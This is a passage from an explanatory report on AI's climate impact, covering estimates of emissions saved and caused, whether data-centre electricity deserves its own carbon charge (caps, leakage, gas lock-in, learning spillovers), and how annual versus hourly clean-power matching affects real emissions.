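DICE-AI limits the emissions that AI can save to 10% of the total, but some researchers expect larger savings. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035 in just three sectors. They put the emissions from all data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so the savings would be at least twice those emissions.

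| Sector | How AI helps | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better forecasts and grid management get more output from wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier, cheaper alternative proteins | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More shared travel and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues assumed that new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They rated each technology on its price, its appeal and how easily people can get it, with higher ratings moving it further up its curve. They then judged how much AI would improve those ratings by 2035.

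The judgements behind the largest savings are very optimistic. Alternative proteins reach 8 to 14% of the market by 2035 without AI and 27 to 50% in the most ambitious scenario, which would mean a huge change in what people eat within a decade. This shift accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes. In the electricity sector, the researchers assume that AI could raise the output of wind and solar plants by up to 20%. Better forecasts can reduce how much clean power grids waste, but they can't increase the available wind or sunlight, so 20% looks like an upper limit.

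The IEA's estimate is lower. Existing AI applications could save around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035 if companies adopted them widely, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). That is about 1.4 billion tonnes. RiEnergia reports that the IEA expects data centres to emit 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly, so a little over a third of the savings would offset those emissions. But the IEA, in *AI and climate change*, warns that nothing now ensures wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal. Companies often lack the data, skills or digital equipment, and some applications could raise emissions, for example if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses.

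Neither estimate includes emissions from AI-led economic growth. After subtracting 500 million tonnes for data centres, the IEA's savings come to about 3% of energy-related emissions. Extra growth alone could cancel those savings, since the agency thinks it might raise energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Ye and colleagues assume AI saves 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the two estimates, and still find that it adds to emissions over the century. They calculate that to prevent this, AI's applications would have to make the world economy 28% less carbon-intensive in the modest case and 90% less in the rapid one.

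The optimistic estimates also leave out AI that helps produce fossil fuels. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract fuel more cheaply, which slows the move away from fossil fuels. Nobody has reliably estimated the size of this effect. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025), a review based partly on the oil company Shell's energy scenarios, concludes that AI should cut more emissions than it causes in the long run, but it concentrates on uses that reduce emissions.

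### Emissions now, savings later

Any savings will come after the emissions. A new battery material or reactor design has to go from the laboratory to a pilot project, then attract funding, win local acceptance and build up a supply chain. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions produced in the meantime AI's "carbon debt". They argue that later savings may offset these emissions but cannot undo the damage already caused. Melted ice sheets, for example, will not refreeze within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

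The cost of the delay depends on how much AI adds to emissions before it starts to reduce them. Suppose AI adds 300 million tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years, then cuts emissions by 300 million tonnes a year for the next ten. At the peak, the extra 3 billion tonnes warm the planet by a little over a thousandth of a degree. If each degree costs $2.2 trillion a year, the damage over the twenty years is around $30 billion, less than a quarter of the $155 billion that a 0.5% boost adds to American GDP in one year. For data centres' own emissions, the cost of the delay is real but modest. It would be far larger if AI also sped up growth throughout a fossil-fuelled economy, or if the savings never came.

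An invention can also help the climate less than its promoters expect. In *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh describes how Sterman used En-ROADS to test what would happen if AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. The climate benefit was negligible. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built.

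Bertelsen (2026), in *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate*, argues that AI's demand for electricity will bring down the cost of clean energy. The American space programme helped create the solar industry by paying very high prices for early panels. Technology companies are now signing contracts for advanced geothermal, fusion and small nuclear plants that have few other buyers. Bertelsen, who heads the Climate Leadership Council, accepts that American power plants will emit more over the next few years than they would without AI. DICE-AI cannot capture any such effect on clean-energy costs because it assumes that clean technology improves at a fixed rate, however much of it AI companies buy. But the solar example alone does not show how much these contracts will lower costs, and the fusion plants may never work commercially.

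### The rebound from growth

Sterman and Turliuk worry most about what they call the indirect rebound, in which AI makes people and companies richer and they spend the money on things that take energy to make or use. In their En-ROADS simulations, reported in MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), data centres' own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and cutting AI's energy intensity by three quarters hardly changes the outcome. But if AI eventually raises world output by 25%, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

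The 25% boost is an example, not a forecast. According to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*, the simulator sets the boost to zero by default because economists disagree so widely about it. The simulator also does not directly model AI-driven climate solutions or oil companies' use of AI, so users can only imitate these by adjusting other settings, such as the price of renewables or fossil fuels. Climate Interactive expects the long-run benefits of AI-driven climate solutions to exceed the carbon debt, a more hopeful view than Sterman and Turliuk's.

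A warmer world can still be a richer one. With DICE's damage function, going from 3.3°C to 3.6°C raises the loss from 3.8% to 4.5% of output, which offsets just under 4% of the gain from a 25% larger economy. If each degree costs 12% of output, as Bilal and Känzig estimated, the extra warming offsets roughly a fifth of the gain. The average person is richer in either case, but someone whose home floods and who gets none of the extra income is not.

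Sterman still thinks the world can keep warming below 2°C while AI grows, if governments price carbon and cut emissions throughout the economy. A larger economy makes that harder because emissions per dollar of output must fall further. If AI raises output by 25%, emissions per dollar must be 20% lower just to keep total emissions where they would have been without AI.

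## Should AI electricity be treated differently from other electricity?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from powering a data centre or a steelworks. If every emitter paid for that harm, AI would need no climate policy of its own. But most emitters pay little or nothing, so some politicians and commentators want to make data centres pay first. Most of their arguments apply equally to any large new user of electricity. The clearest difference is that data centres can move abroad more easily than most users, which is a reason to charge AI less.

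### One price for every tonne

Suppose a government wants to cut emissions by 20 million tonnes a year, and only data centres and coal-burning utilities can make the cuts. The first tonne costs each group almost nothing to cut. Each million tonnes a group cuts raises the cost of cutting its next tonne by $8 for data centres and $2 for utilities. Each group cuts emissions until the next tonne would cost more than the carbon price it pays.

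| Carbon price | Cut by data centres (million tonnes) | Cut by utilities (million tonnes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 for both | 4 | 16 | $320 million |
| $80 for data centres, $20 for utilities | 10 | 10 | $500 million |
| $160 for data centres only | 20 | 0 | $1,600 million |

The same cut in emissions costs 56% more under the unequal prices, because data centres spend up to $80 to avoid a tonne that a utility could avoid for just over $20. The single price also works if the government doesn't know which group can cut emissions more cheaply.

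This argument depends on the government being able to charge everyone for carbon emissions. Direct carbon prices cover only about 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Windorf and Ye (2026) explain in *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* that 14 US states have some form of carbon pricing but the federal government has none. They consider an economy-wide price the most efficient policy and present single-sector prices as a substitute when there isn't one.

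Economists call this second-best reasoning. If part of the ideal policy is unavailable, the best version of the rest may change too. Suppose the government in the example cannot charge utilities, and each tonne does $190 of damage. Charging data centres $190 a tonne would cut emissions by about 24 million tonnes, avoiding $4.5 billion of damage at a cost of $2.3 billion. Charging utilities as well would add another $9 billion of net benefit. The charge on data centres alone captures only a fifth of the possible gain, but it is still worthwhile provided the emissions don't simply move elsewhere.

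A narrow carbon price can sometimes cut emissions more cheaply than a broad one. Goulder, Hafstead and Williams (2024) explain in *Is Broader Always Better?* that a carbon price raises the cost of goods and so reduces what wages can buy, which further discourages work that income tax already discourages. This effect is stronger in some sectors than others. In their simulations of the American economy, a price on the power sector alone achieved modest cuts more cheaply than a price on all sectors. The broad price was always cheaper once the cuts were large enough, because the cost of passing up cheap cuts elsewhere grows roughly with the square of the total cut.

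That result supports charging power plants for their emissions, whoever uses the electricity. The case for charging only data centres is mostly political. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* observes that American voters dislike both carbon taxes and data centres, and might accept a tax that does not appear on their bills. Such a tax could later spread to other users. Goulder and colleagues note that the European Union's carbon market has become broader and stricter over time. But the tax could also stay limited to data centres if legislators decide that is enough.

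### AI's small share of emissions

The United Nations University's estimate of 189 million tonnes for all data centres in 2025 is about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI causes only part of that. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, says in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles are also increasing electricity demand. It argues that high electricity use is a problem for policy only if it causes some definite harm.

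Climate damage is a definite harm, and reducing it can be worthwhile even when the source is small. If each tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, avoiding a million tonnes at $50 each produces a net benefit of $140 million, whether the industry emits 2 million tonnes or 2 billion. A small share of emissions limits both the benefits and the cost of a policy. The objection that AI's share is small is stronger when it concerns political effort. A legislature that passes one climate law in a decade would waste most of the opportunity by applying it only to data centres.

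AI's share of emissions is much larger in the American power industry. In 2025, *Rising Demand, Rising Stakes for the Electricity Grid*, from the energy-modelling project Open Energy Outlook, estimated that growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the industry's 2030 emissions by 30%. The Dallas Fed's middle scenarios suggest a smaller effect, with data centres adding about 240 million tonnes a year by 2028, or 16% of the industry's 2025 emissions.

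### Electricity under an emissions cap

In the European Union, power plants and many factories must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU caps the supply of allowances. If a new data centre in Frankfurt causes a gas plant to emit another 280,000 tonnes a year, the plant's owner buys another 280,000 allowances. This pushes up the price until other companies, perhaps a cement maker in Spain, cut their emissions by the same amount. Total emissions don't change if the cap is fixed. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022) call this the waterbed effect in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed only moves the water elsewhere.

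An extra charge on AI would then do nothing for the climate, since any emissions it prevented would leave more allowances for the cement works to use. The data centre also already pays for carbon through its electricity price. Nguyen and Moscovici (2026) put the allowance price at around €70 in 2026, which adds about €28 to the cost of a MWh from a gas plant.

But the European cap isn't completely fixed. When companies hold more than 833 million unused allowances, a mechanism called the market stability reserve withholds some of the allowances due for auction. If the surplus is well above that level, the reserve takes 24% of it each year. The EU then permanently cancels whatever the reserve holds above a second threshold.

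If data centres use a million extra allowances, the surplus shrinks by a million. The reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year, so it takes in 240,000 fewer allowances in the first year and about 182,000 fewer in the second (24% of the remaining 760,000). After three years it has taken in about 560,000 fewer. If the EU would have cancelled all of those, total emissions end up about 560,000 tonnes higher. According to the Öko-Institut, the European Commission has proposed returning the rate to 12% from 2028, which would reduce the three-year figure to about 320,000.

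Timing can reverse the effect. Once the surplus falls below 833 million allowances, the reserve stops taking them in, and further demand no longer affects the total. If companies expect data centres to make allowances scarce in the 2030s, they may cut emissions now and save their allowances. The reserve then takes in more, and the EU cancels more. In Bruninx and Ovaere's simulation of a design the Commission proposed in 2021, one extra tonne of demand could raise total emissions by up to 2.7 tonnes or reduce them by up to 2.4, depending on when it occurred.

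Governments can also loosen a cap when it becomes expensive. In April 2026, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, in a measure linked to high energy prices. EU negotiators agreed in October to keep cancelling them, but only when the reserve holds more than 700 million, up from 400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). More allowances can now stay in the reserve and return to the market later. If AI raises electricity and allowance prices further, it could add pressure for similar changes.

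American regional caps are also flexible. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits power plants' emissions in several northeastern states, releases extra allowances from a reserve when their price rises above a set level. A data centre that pushes the price that high can therefore raise total emissions. Member states can also import electricity from neighbours that the cap does not cover.

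The waterbed effect and its exceptions apply equally to a data centre, a steelworks or a heat pump. In Europe, an extra carbon charge on AI would achieve little in years when the cap is firm. Where there is no cap, this objection to a charge doesn't apply.

### Data centres that move abroad

A company can avoid one country's charge on AI electricity by building its data centres in another. Technology companies have repeatedly told American regulators that they could invest elsewhere if electricity rates are unfavourable, according to the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). Some governments compete for that investment. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, cite an estimate that data centres in many Southeast Asian countries pay about 7% less for grid power than a typical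 industrial customer. Bertelsen argues that data centres built outside the United States would usually emit more, since China, India and Malaysia rely heavily on coal. If so, a high charge could raise world emissions. HeraldNet's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage* acknowledges this risk but still argues for a tax.

Economists call this shift in emissions carbon leakage. If a charge deters 1 MWh of computing, emissions at home fall by the home grid's marginal rate, e_home. If a share l of that computing moves abroad, foreign emissions rise by l × e_abroad. The best charge covers only the difference:

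Charge per MWh = social cost of carbon × (e_home − l × e_abroad)

For example, if a tonne of CO2 does $190 of climate damage and electricity emits 0.42 tonnes per MWh at home and 0.60 abroad, the charge without leakage is $80 per MWh. If half of the deterred computing moves abroad, each MWh deterred at home avoids only 0.12 tonnes, and the charge falls to $23. The table also shows the result for cleaner foreign grids.

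| Share of deterred load that moves | Foreign grid at 0.10 tonnes per MWh | Foreign grid at 0.42 | Foreign grid at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 25% | $75 | $60 | $51 |
| 50% | $70 | $40 | $23 |
| 75% | $66 | $20 | −$6 |
| 100% | $61 | $0 | −$34 |

A negative charge is a subsidy. With the dirtiest foreign grid in the table, the best charge reaches zero when 70% of the load moves abroad.

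The lower charge is right for computing that might leave, but it gives companies that stay too little reason to choose clean power. An operator that stays and switches to newly built clean power avoids the full 0.42 tonnes. A government can allow for both responses by charging $80 for each MWh of grid power and paying back $57 for every MWh a data centre uses, whatever its source. An operator on grid power then pays a net $23 per MWh, but still saves $80 by switching to clean power. The EU gives factories free allowances for a similar reason. In November 2026, negotiators agreed to provide about 121 million more for energy-intensive sectors at risk of moving (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026).

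A tariff would be another solution. Hoel (1993) showed in *Should a Carbon Tax Be Differentiated Across Sectors?* that countries with a carbon tax should apply the same rate to every sector if they can use tariffs on all traded goods. If they can't, sectors likely to move abroad should pay a lower rate. Slow Boring proposes something like a tariff for computing, with penalties for American companies that use data centres in foreign countries without a carbon price. This would be hard to enforce because computing services cross borders without passing through customs.

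It is uncertain what share of data-centre projects would move abroad to avoid a charge on their electricity. A charge of $80 per megawatt-hour on the roughly 200 TWh that American data centres use would cost $16 billion a year. That is about 2% of the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are set to spend on data centres in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). A charge that small seems unlikely to drive most projects out of the country. Other countries also have limited capacity to host them. Kenya, for example, cancelled a data-centre deal with Microsoft because it lacked enough power, according to the Energy for Growth Hub, a research organisation. But a company choosing between two equally good sites might pick the cheaper one even if the saving were small, and a charge in one American state would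 be easier to avoid than a national one.

AI differs from most other electricity uses because a company can train a model almost anywhere with power and a good data connection, whereas a hospital, for example, has to be near its patients. Aluminium smelters have similar freedom over where to locate, and economists have long used this to justify lower carbon charges for them.

### Who should judge the uses of electricity?

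AI's benefits probably exceed its climate damage overall, and some people see that as a reason not to intervene in its electricity use. A Slow Boring essay describes a hypothetical "National Cancer Shield", a machine that prevents all cancer in America but needs 100 TWh of new electricity. Building it would clearly be right, even if it ran largely on gas. The essay concludes that when someone invents a valuable new use of electricity, the best level of emissions goes up.

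A carbon charge would stop only those uses of electricity that are worth less than their full cost, including climate damage. It would not stop anyone from building a machine that could end cancer. If that machine ran on gas for a year, it would emit 40 million tonnes of CO2 and cause $7.6 billion of damage, which is tiny compared with the value of ending cancer.

ITIF objects to the claim that data centres are "hogging" the grid, because it implies that their work is less valuable than other uses of power. The blogger energyprof, in *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, argues that AI is too new for anyone to know how much energy it deserves, and that the right carbon price would let companies decide which applications are worth running. These are good reasons for governments not to judge which computing is worthwhile. They also support a carbon price, and exempting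 AI from it would favour one use of electricity over the rest.

They also count against taxing AI itself. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. The tax would also be the same whether the electricity was clean or dirty. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts from across the political spectrum want the tax system to stay neutral.

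Leaving the decision to buyers has weaknesses too. What people will pay depends on how rich they are, and Slow Boring notes that the warming will do most harm in the tropics, where few people are likely to share in American AI profits. Nelder wants a public debate about whether AI's benefits justify decades of extra emissions. A carbon price charges companies for the damage, but it doesn't compensate the people who suffer it unless governments send them the money.

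Prices are also not enough to allocate power where it is rationed. The Hubstack's *More data centers = more power problems?* warns that without planning, utilities sell to whoever can connect and pay fastest, regardless of long-term economic value. In 2024, demand from bitcoin miners led to widespread power cuts in Iran. Someone has to choose who gets scarce power, even if they choose to serve customers in the order they apply. But political selection has a poor record. The Energy for Growth Hub describes secret, politically driven deals that left countries with unsustainable debt and strained grids.

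### Bills and local pollution

A carbon charge would do little to reduce the higher electricity bills that critics of data centres often cite. ITIF blames those bills on market rules. In some regions, utilities pay generators a fee to reserve capacity for forecast demand, so households can pay more before a data centre opens. Where utilities pay only for electricity delivered, similar growth in demand has not caused the same jump in prices.

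Evidence is mixed on whether data centres pay their share of electricity costs. AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* reports that Virginia's legislative auditor found current rates charge them appropriately. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases and doubts utilities' claims that they protect other customers from these costs.

Crampes and Estache use a simple model to show why existing customers usually lose at first when a data centre joins the grid. Suppose the grid's power plants are fully used and the data centre needs 10% of their output. The price must rise until other customers cut their use by that amount. If a 10% price increase makes them use 2% less, the price has to rise by about 50%. Once more plants are built, the price can fall back to the cost of supply. In the model, existing customers recover their losses only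 if the data centre pays for the capacity it needs and doesn't have too much bargaining power. A steelworks that needed as much electricity would affect prices in the same way.

Local air pollution also needs its own remedy, such as exhaust controls on gas turbines. In June 2026, Virginia's Senate proposed a fee on data centres' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Critics are right that these problems need separate tools, but solving them would still leave the climate damage unpaid for.

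### Fast growth and long-lived gas plants

New electricity use isn't automatically worse than old. If a 40-year-old smelter and a new data centre share a grid, saving 1 MWh at either reduces output from the same gas plant. The case for treating the data centre differently is that its arrival can determine which power plants companies build next.

Suppose gas power costs $60 per MWh, half of it for building the plant and half for running it, and equally reliable clean power costs $70. If the gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, a carbon price above $25 a tonne makes clean power cheaper. Once the gas plant exists, its owner will keep running it as long as revenue covers the $30 running cost. Clean power can then replace it only if the carbon price exceeds $100 a tonne. A government that expects to price carbon properly in ten years therefore has reason to influence what companies build now.

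The research group Global Energy Monitor, cited by Nelder, counts 189 gigawatts of proposed American gas capacity tied to data centres. If all the gas plants in development in the country were built, including those for other customers, they would enlarge the American gas fleet by about two-thirds, but many will never open. Open Energy Outlook projects that data centres could keep more than 25 gigawatts of ageing coal capacity open in parts of the PJM region, which includes Virginia.

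Bertelsen cites a more hopeful forecast from the US Energy Information Administration, in which zero-carbon sources and storage make up about 90% of net capacity additions through 2035, even in the high-demand scenario. But the net figure subtracts plants that close, so companies could still build many gas plants while retiring old coal ones. American generation in 2025 was 14% higher than the agency had projected in 2022, and most of the unexpected increase came from running gas plants more.

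A factory boom or a rapid switch to electric cars could also lead to new gas plants. AI stands out because so much demand is arriving quickly and in a few places. That supports rules for all large new loads, with a size threshold that would cover both data centres and smelters. A believable promise of a future carbon price would also help, because investors would hesitate to build gas plants that might soon become unprofitable.

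### A few buyers who can pay

A government can charge a few hundred large data centres far more easily than millions of households. The data centres' electricity is already metered, and their owners are among the world's richest companies. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who proposed a carbon fee on data centres and cryptocurrency miners, said that technology companies have "more money than God" (Axios, *Whitehouse sets a marker on data center power spike*, 2025).

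Wealth alone is a weak reason for a carbon charge, because a government that wants more money from rich companies can tax their profits without discouraging their electricity use. A charge is less likely to cause hardship when companies can afford it, and it is cheaper to collect from a small number of buyers. But steelworks and smelters also have metered electricity and few owners, so a charge on them would be easy to collect too, although many have thinner profits.

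Charging AI specifically would be harder, because nobody meters its electricity separately. Even defining a data centre takes work. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, who propose a tax on data centres' revenue, would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and some small local operators. Their proposal also needs detailed rules for companies that use their own data centres and so have no sales to tax. A carbon charge on metered electricity would avoid the revenue problem, but it would still need a definition of a data centre.

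### Learning that makes clean power cheaper for others

The first buyers of a new technology pay high prices while manufacturers learn to make it cheaply. Suppose advanced geothermal power costs $100 per MWh when companies have built 1 gigawatt, and the cost falls by 20% each time total capacity doubles. At 8 gigawatts it costs about $51, which is less than gas power at $60. Later buyers benefit without paying the early ones anything, so companies buy too little of the technology at first. Economists call this benefit a learning spillover, and it would justify a subsidy even if carbon had the right price.

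AI companies are making some of these early purchases. Bertelsen lists Google's contracts for advanced geothermal power and for a gas plant in Illinois that would capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide, Amazon's work on small reactors with X-energy, and Microsoft's agreement to buy power from the fusion company Helion. Companies will learn more about cutting costs from some of these projects than from others. Unlike solar farms, many American nuclear plants cost more as companies built more of them. Microsoft and Google have also agreed to buy power from reactors due to restart in Pennsylvania and Iowa. Those deals can add clean electricity, but engineers learn little about building cheaper new plants by reopening old ones.

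AI companies are unusually good early customers because they can afford to pay extra for power that runs around the clock. But they aren't the only ones, as the steelmaker Nucor signed an agreement with Helion after Microsoft did. A subsidy for electricity from new kinds of power plant could reward both Microsoft and Nucor for buying early, and would pay nothing for another ordinary solar farm.

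## Which policies tie AI growth to clean power, and how well do they work?

Policies can tie AI's growth to clean power by making fossil power more expensive, by making clean power cheaper or easier to use, or by limiting how many data centres open. Carbon prices have the best record of cutting emissions. Clean-power purchases are far more common, but they can work well or hardly at all, depending on when the plants generate and whether those plants would have existed without the buyer. American regulators have mostly written rules that protect other customers from higher bills but still let data centres run on gas.

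### A carbon price on fossil power

A carbon price makes fossil power more expensive, coal most of all, so it changes both which existing plants run and which new ones companies build. It would probably have little effect on the amount of AI, because electricity is a small part of what AI companies spend.

In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that most had cut emissions, by 5 to 21%, or 4 to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The cut was larger in Britain's power sector, where the government added its own charge to the European carbon price in 2013. The economist Marion Leroutier estimated that this charge reduced the sector's emissions by 20 to 26% on average over the next few years. But Britain had spare gas plants that could replace coal at once. Where gas already meets the extra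 demand, a carbon price has to make new clean plants worth building, which takes longer.

Free allowances can also weaken a carbon price. China's carbon market has given power plants free allowances in proportion to the electricity they generate. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh), gets free allowances for 0.80 and faces a price of $10 a tonne. It pays 50 cents per MWh instead of $8.50. The owner still gains by making the plant more efficient, but the carbon price adds little to the cost of the electricity, so a data centre has little reason to switch to wind. The United States has no federal carbon price, so it relies mostly on voluntary purchases and connection rules.

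### A day of solar power and a night of gas

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes annual matching as still the predominant way companies count clean power. Under this method, a company that uses 1 million MWh in a year and buys 1 million MWh of wind and solar output calls its electricity 100% renewable, whatever time of day the plants ran. Under hourly matching, a purchase counts only against electricity the company uses in the same hour, usually on the same grid.

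A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 2,400 MWh a day. Its operator could buy the same amount from a solar farm that generates 240 megawatts from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. (Real solar output rises and falls, but a constant rate keeps the arithmetic simple.) In those ten hours the data centre would use 1,000 MWh, and the other 1,400 MWh of solar output would go to the grid. If gas plants supplied the data centre for the remaining 14 hours, they would generate 1,400 MWh and release 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

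The annual method gives a clean share of 100%. The hourly method adds up, for each hour, whichever is smaller of clean supply and demand:

Hourly clean share = 1,000 / 2,400 = 42%

How much the data centre adds to emissions depends on what the exported solar power replaces and on whether the solar farm would have opened without the contract, so it can't be calculated from either figure.

| Situation | Tonnes reported, annual matching | Tonnes reported, hourly matching | Tonnes actually added |
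|---|---|---|---|
| New solar farm, and its exports replace gas | 0 | 560 | 0 |
| New solar farm, but the grid already has surplus solar by day | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Solar farm that would have opened anyway, with gas meeting extra demand all day | 0 | 560 | 960 |

Annual matching accounts for emissions accurately when a solar farm's exports to the grid replace as much gas power as the data centre uses at night. It becomes less accurate as a region builds more solar farms, because midday exports then replace other solar power. Hourly matching avoids that problem but still counts solar farms that would have opened anyway.

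Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, call the mismatch between consumption and credited generation a "timing wedge". In their model, uneven demand from AI makes it larger. They also compared areas near AI data centres with similar areas before and after companies released large AI models, and estimated that the releases raised nearby fossil generation by hundreds of gigawatt-hours. This estimate is much less secure than their theoretical model because companies rarely disclose when and where they train AI models. They relied mainly on release dates, which can fall months after training ends.

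A battery could carry the midday surplus into the night. If it loses 15% of the energy it stores, the solar farm must generate about 2,650 MWh a day, 10% more than before. Covering cloudy days is more expensive. If clouds cut output by three quarters, the battery has to supply more than 1,700 MWh saved from earlier days, and equipment big enough for that sits idle for most of the year.

### Additionality

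A clean-power purchase has additionality if it causes clean generation that would not otherwise have existed. Whether it does depends heavily on the type of contract. A renewable energy certificate is a tradable record that a plant generated one MWh, and companies can buy "unbundled" certificates without buying the electricity. If a wind farm earns $40 per MWh for its power and $2 for the certificate, the extra $2 will rarely determine whether a developer builds it. A power purchase agreement is more likely to affect that decision because it fixes the developer's price for ten years or more.

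*Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, scores these choices. A high score means an investment cuts emissions well beyond what was already expected, relative to the capital it needs. An ordinary American grid connection scores zero.

| How the data centre gets its power | Score (−10 to 10) |
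|---|---|
| Grid, with a contract for new nuclear or advanced geothermal | 7.1 |
| Grid, with a contract for wind or solar | 4.7 |
| Off-grid, about 95% clean with gas backup | 3.4 |
| Grid, with unbundled certificates | 0.2 |
| Off-grid, with investment split equally between gas and renewables | −2.2 |
| On-site gas for seven years, then the grid | −3.3 |
| Off-grid gas permanently | −9.0 |

The scores include credit for helping new technologies become cheaper, so they don't measure tonnes avoided. They also give wind and solar contracts more credit than some power-system models do. Suppose investors would build 10 gigawatts of solar farms in a region because that is all the market can support. A technology company signs contracts with 3 gigawatts of new farms. If their output lowers midday prices enough to make investors cancel 3 gigawatts of other farms, the region still ends up with 10,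 so the contracts have added nothing even though every farm under contract is new.

### What power-system models find

In *The Influence of Demand-Side Data Granularity*, Ricks and Jenkins (2024) simulated which plants companies would build and run by 2030 in California and PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, with and without clean-power purchases covering 15% of commercial and industrial demand. Annual matching had no effect on capacity, generation or emissions in either region. Hourly matching cut emissions in both, but notably less when buyers had to match only 80% or 90% of their demand instead of 100%. With the lower targets, buyers could rely on the grid in the hours that were hardest to match, so they bought less of the storage and round-the-clock clean power that replaces fossil plants.

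Riepin and Brown (2024) modelled the same choice in Europe, studying the cost of round-the-clock clean power and its effects on the rest of the grid. In their main case, companies that account for a tenth of Ireland's commercial and industrial demand, about 220 megawatts, buy clean power in 2025. Without any purchases, 54% of their electricity would be carbon-free, measured hour by hour. Annual matching raises that to 83%.

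| Purchasing target in Ireland | Extra cost compared with annual matching |
|---|---|
| 90–95% hourly, with solar, wind and batteries | Small |
| 98% hourly, with solar, wind and batteries | 54% |
| 100% hourly, with solar, wind and batteries | More than double the cost of 98% |
| 100% hourly, adding long-duration storage | 42% |
| 100% hourly, also adding round-the-clock clean plants | 15% |

The buyers need 4.0 gigawatts of wind and solar farms to match their electricity use every hour with only solar, wind and batteries, compared with 1.3 gigawatts for annual matching. Full hourly matching cuts the Irish power sector's emissions by 0.6 million tonnes a year, or 14%. By 2030, when the grid is cleaner, it cuts emissions by 0.4 million tonnes, compared with 0.2 million for annual matching.

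The studies disagree about annual matching. Riepin and Brown found that in Germany it cut emissions by 11.1 million tonnes a year, compared with 14 million for full hourly matching. This is probably because their contracted plants come on top of the capacity in national climate plans, whereas investors in the American model can respond to the contracts by building less elsewhere. Annual matching may therefore work where governments fix the amount of other clean capacity but do little where the market decides it.

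Hydrogen plants also use a lot of electricity, so they raise the same question. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews models in which hourly matching consistently limits the added emissions, while annual matching gives mixed results. In one model, hydrogen made under annual matching causes more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas. In another, annual matching can be good enough if the grid is fairly clean or the hydrogen plant can stop when the wind drops. Most data centres can't stop so easily, which makes hourly matching more useful and more expensive for them.

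Google, which plans to match its own electricity use hourly by 2030, funded both Ricks and Jenkins's study and Riepin and Brown's. In *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization*, Meta researchers Avila, He and colleagues (2025) instead propose matching tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than MWh, using marginal emission rates. A data centre that uses 700,000 MWh a year on a gas-heavy grid, adding 280,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, could balance those emissions with 280,000 MWh of new wind power that displaces coal. Solar power sold into a midday surplus would earn no credit.

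Carbon matching directs money towards the dirtiest grids, where each wind farm avoids the most emissions. But it doesn't solve the additionality problem, since a coal-heavy region might have built the wind farm anyway. It also gives companies less reason to pay for storage or nuclear power near their data centres. Grids will need both once adding cheap wind and solar power no longer cuts emissions much.

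### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision

Thousands of companies report emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so its rules influence which contracts they sign. Its 2015 guidance asks companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the grid's average emission rate. The market-based method gives a company credit for its certificates and contracts and allows annual matching.

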